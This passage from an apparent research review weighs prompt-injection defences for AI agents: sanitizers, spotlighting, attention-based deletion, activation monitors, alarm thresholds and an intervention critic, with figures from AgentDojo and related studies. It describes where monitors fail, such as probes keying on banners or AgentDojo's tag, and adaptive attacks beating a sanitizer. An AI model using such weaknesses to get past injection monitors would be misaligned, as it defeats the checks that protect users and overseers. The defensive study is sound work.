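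By contrast, PromptGuard 2, the classifier on Gemma 4, did not lower performance on AgentDojo when there were no attacks, and Gemma's scores on five other tool-use benchmarks were identical with and without it. But it let through 16% of attacks, and the agent completed far fewer of the users' own tasks under attack than it did with no defence.

The 83.0% completion rate for undefended GPT-4o may be too high. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates AgentDojo results from stored logs on 76 of the tasks. Its completion rates for the classifier and for repeating the request are within three points of those in the table, but its rate for the undefended agent is 67.1%. If 67.1% is the right baseline, the sanitizer and spotlighting did not lower the completion rate, and the classifier lowered it by 25 points instead of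 42.

To find out why the sanitizer lowered completion, Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks that failed more often with it in at least two of three runs. In seven, the sanitizer had kept the necessary information and the agent made its own mistake. In the other two, the sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. They report no false positives for the sanitizer, so the false-positive count must leave out some of the harm from rewriting. The sanitizer's protection was perfect only against AgentDojo's standard attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to it, 30% succeeded in the Slack tasks.

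Spotlighting has little to recommend it on these results. Gemma 4 completed four fewer harmless tasks with it, which could be chance, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. *AgentShield* (2026) tested AgentDojo's delimiter version on four models, with 512 runs per model in each condition, and found no benefit or a worse result on three of them. (One of the three, GPT-5-mini, resisted every attack anyway.)

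Testing a defence on one benchmark is not enough to establish that it preserves performance. Repeating the user's request after each tool output appears not to hurt performance on AgentDojo, but Dhouib and colleagues found that it cut Gemma's score on BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool use, from 57% to 33%. It also cut the score of Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Nano on a set of workplace tasks from 21.3% to 12.9%.

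### Removing suspected instructions

A narrower approach deletes only the text that looks like an instruction. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a way to find such text from a model's attention weights, which measure how much each input token influences the next output token:

1. Tell a model to do whatever the document says.
2. Have it produce a single token.
3. Find the stretch of the document that received the most attention, and delete it if the weight passes a threshold.
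4. Repeat up to five times, or until there is nothing left to delete.

The method in *PISanitizer* reads a model's internals, as a monitor does, but then changes the input. Across six sets of long texts, it deleted an average of 0.81 tokens from each clean document, with no measurable loss of quality. When a document contained an injection, about a fifth of the tokens it deleted were legitimate on average. *PISanitizer* suggests that losing legitimate tokens is why a model's code completions stayed slightly worse than they were without an attack. The test on agents used InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures attack success but not completed tasks, so it can't show how much such deletions reduce an agent's performance.

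Agents' performance probably suffers more from wrongful deletions, because tool outputs often contain instructions that agents should follow. When an agent is changing a password, for example, the website may tell it to enter a code from the user's inbox, and the agent can't finish if a defence deletes that instruction. Dhouib and colleagues found a similar failure in models trained to resist injections, which sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user for the code.

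Fixed rules can also delete too much. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitizer that removes any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, together with the new account number. This blocks a common kind of invoice fraud, but a supplier who really has changed banks won't get paid. The sanitizer in *VIGIL* (2026) deletes step-by-step procedures and words such as "must", "should" and "never" from tool descriptions. A payment tool whose description includes "You must check the balance before making a transfer" would lose that warning.

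More precise deletion may avoid most of these losses. *CommandSans* (2025) removes only the tokens that give instructions to an AI, and reports that this cut attack success on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without lowering task completion.

### How false alarms add up

An activation monitor affects a harmless task only if it raises an alarm, but in a long task it has many chances to do so. If the monitor has a false positive rate (FPR) of p at each step, and alarms at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

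P(interrupted) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5% per step, a monitor has a 22% chance of interrupting a harmless 50-step task (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). If every alarm ended the task, an agent that would otherwise complete 80% of these tasks would complete about 62%. In a chat, blocking 0.5% of harmless requests would lower the invented model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 80% to 79.6%. To interrupt no more than 1% of harmless 50-step tasks, the monitor would need an FPR of about 0.02% per step.

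The break-even false-positive rate falls as tasks get longer. With spotlighting, Gemma 4 failed about 5% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A monitor that ends the task at every alarm loses fewer tasks than that only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.5% per step in ten-step tasks, or 0.1% in 50-step tasks.

Alarms in the same task are probably not independent, because the agent keeps earlier tool outputs in its context. A page that looks suspicious at step 3 may still raise the score at step 30. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits that hold whatever the correlation:

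p ≤ P(interrupted) ≤ min(1, np)

If a monitor's false positive rate averages 0.5% per step, false alarms will interrupt between 0.5% and 25% of 50-step tasks. The figure is 0.5% if the same few tasks trigger an alarm at every step, and 25% if no task triggers more than one. Positive correlation between steps therefore reduces the number of interrupted tasks, but it concentrates the harm. Suppose the monitor has a false positive rate of 10% per step in the 5% of tasks that involve computer security, and raises no false alarms in the rest. The average is still 0.5% per step, and only about 5% of 50-step tasks are interrupted, but these include nearly every security task.

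A deployer can avoid guessing at the correlation by setting the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task. The false positive rate then applies to whole tasks.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Gao used this kind of threshold to audit activation monitors in four settings, two of which involve agents. Researchers usually report a monitor's AUROC (also called AUC), which measures how well it ranks attacks above harmless cases. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and most thresholds that contribute to the AUROC would raise too many false alarms to use.

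The main agent test ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on AgentDojo. Every case contained an injection, and the agent attempted each case up to ten times. The monitor read the activations just after the agent received the injected tool output, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao set thresholds on 100 separate cases, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% or 10% of cases, then tested the thresholds once on new cases. For comparison, a text-only monitor combined word statistics with forecasts from a larger language model.

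| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Attacks caught, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Attacks caught, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.79 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, last token | 0.80 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Activations, averaged over the request | 0.92 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor with by far the best AUROC caught no attacks at the 5% target because of the highest-scoring safe cases. For a 5% target with 95% confidence, the threshold has to be the second-highest score among the 100 calibration cases. Two safe cases with extreme scores can push that threshold above every attack's score while barely changing the AUROC. The gap in AUROC between this monitor and the others is inexact, because its AUROC refers to single attempts and theirs to whole cases.

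When the target false-alarm rate was 10%, the last-token monitor's actual rate was 18.7%. There would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The new tasks evidently differed from the old ones in a way that affected the monitor, even though the agent and the benchmark were the same. SALLIE's validation limit failed in a similar way.

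Every case contained an injection, and an alarm counted as false if the agent ignored the injection, so these false alarms don't translate directly into lost harmless tasks. Many deployers would want to know about such attempts. Gao doesn't measure completed tasks or the downsides of intervening, and only 38 cases had a successful attack, short of the planned minimum of 40.

The other agent test used a web agent that operates SuiteCRM, a customer-management program, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would fail its task. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent groups of harmless runs to set it with. Even the strictest threshold, the highest score seen in m harmless groups, has a 0.95ᵐ chance of giving a false alarm rate above 5%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 59 groups. By the same formula, a target false alarm rate of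 0.5% would take 598.

The audit gives more reason for caution about thresholds than about activations. Activations did help in the two settings without agents, which concerned high-stakes prompts and predicting refusals. Adding them to a text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% target from 38% to 64% in one and from 61% to 72% in the other. Reading them also added no measurable delay to a single request.

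A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting something other than the attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on an agent that reads screenshots of web pages, some with a banner containing malicious instructions. The probe separated pages with the banner from clean pages almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then replaced the instructions with gibberish in the same font, colour and position, and couldn't show that the probe distinguished the malicious banners from the meaningless ones. They tested only 20 pages of each kind, so the probe may still have had some ability to tell them apart. Cookie notices and advertisements are common on real websites, so a probe that reacts to banners would often interrupt harmless tasks. Because the test replayed recorded tasks, it didn't measure the completion rate or FPR with a working alarm.

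AgentDojo has a similar shortcut, because its attack templates wrap the injected text in the same tag. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that a rule that looks only for this tag catches all 352 unsafe actions in its sample but also flags 37% of the safe ones. One of SPILLWAY's rules removes text inside this tag, which would do nothing against an attacker who leaves the tag out. PIShield flagged every harmless text in the SALLIE test, which also shows that a detector's results depend on the data behind it.

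### A critic whose warnings lowered success

Gao cites *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a study in which accurate warnings made agents perform worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on 7,636 steps from recorded runs to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The resulting critic had an AUROC of 0.94. It reads text and has no access to the agent's activations, and the study included no attacks.

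When the critic predicted failure with a probability above 60%, one version of the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other version kept the action but sent the agent a message saying that it might lead to failure and asking it to reconsider. The critic could intervene up to three times per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores.

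| Agent's model | HotPotQA: no critic | Undo and retry | Warning | ALFWorld: no critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA, while the other two models lost between 2 and 7. All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, one agent had the right answer at once, but the critic intervened and the agent began searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

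Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d). For MiniMax, r was about 12% and d about 35%, so the agent would have to fail more than roughly 74% of its tasks for the critic to help. On HotPotQA, it failed 36%. On ALFWorld, where all the agents usually failed, the critic made little difference or helped slightly.

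A better critic would not have solved the problem. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen completed 57% of tasks without interventions, 51% when the critic triggered them, and 49% when they came at random moments at the same rate. Even with perfect predictions and interventions only on tasks that would have failed, the gain would have been 4 to 8 points. Picking the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11 points.

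The AUROC may also overstate a predictor's usefulness. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Only telling good attempts from bad helps in deciding when to interrupt. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions using the same number of attempts for each.

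The formula is even less favourable to a security monitor. A harmless task contains no attack to protect the agent from, so the formula reduces almost entirely to its second term, the successes that the response turns into failures.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

How much a false alarm reduces performance therefore depends heavily on the response to it. In the earlier example, the agent completes 80% of harmless 50-step tasks, and the monitor interrupts 22% of them.

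Stopping the task lowers performance the most, by 17.7 points. It can also leave the user worse off, for instance if the agent has cancelled a hotel booking but not yet made the new one. Blocking a single action and letting the agent carry on should lower performance less. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* notes that counting every blocked task as failed understates utility, because an agent may find another way. Its evidence comes from a filter that decides before the task begins which tools the agent may use. The filter cut attack success to 6.5%, and the agent still completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, about as many as without the filter.

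Dropping or rewriting the suspect text makes the monitor the first stage of an input transformation that changes only flagged outputs. GPT-4o completed 11% fewer tasks when the sanitizer rewrote everything. If the sanitizer did the same damage only in the interrupted tasks, the loss would be about 2 points. The real loss could be larger, because a monitor for injections is most likely to flag outputs that contain legitimate instructions, which are the outputs the agent most needs. This response has a clear advantage under attack, because the agent can still finish the user's task. The sanitizer raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 50% to 69%, while the classifier lowered it to 21%.

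In the critic study, undoing the last step and retrying turned 15% to 35% of successes into failures, depending on the model. At those rates, the invented agent would lose about 3 to 6 points. This is a rough estimate, because the critic often intervened several times in a task and the figures include the effect of the written warnings. Retrying also does little good if the agent opens the same page and the monitor flags it again. Some actions can't be undone. An agent that has already sent an email may send it again when it retries, and one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks counts as failed if the recipient gets two messages.

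Asking a person could keep the loss in completed tasks close to zero if the person answers promptly and correctly, but it takes up that person's time. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would get about 250 false alarms a day (1,000 × 50 × 0.005), however strongly the alarms are correlated. At two minutes each, answering them would take one employee more than eight hours.
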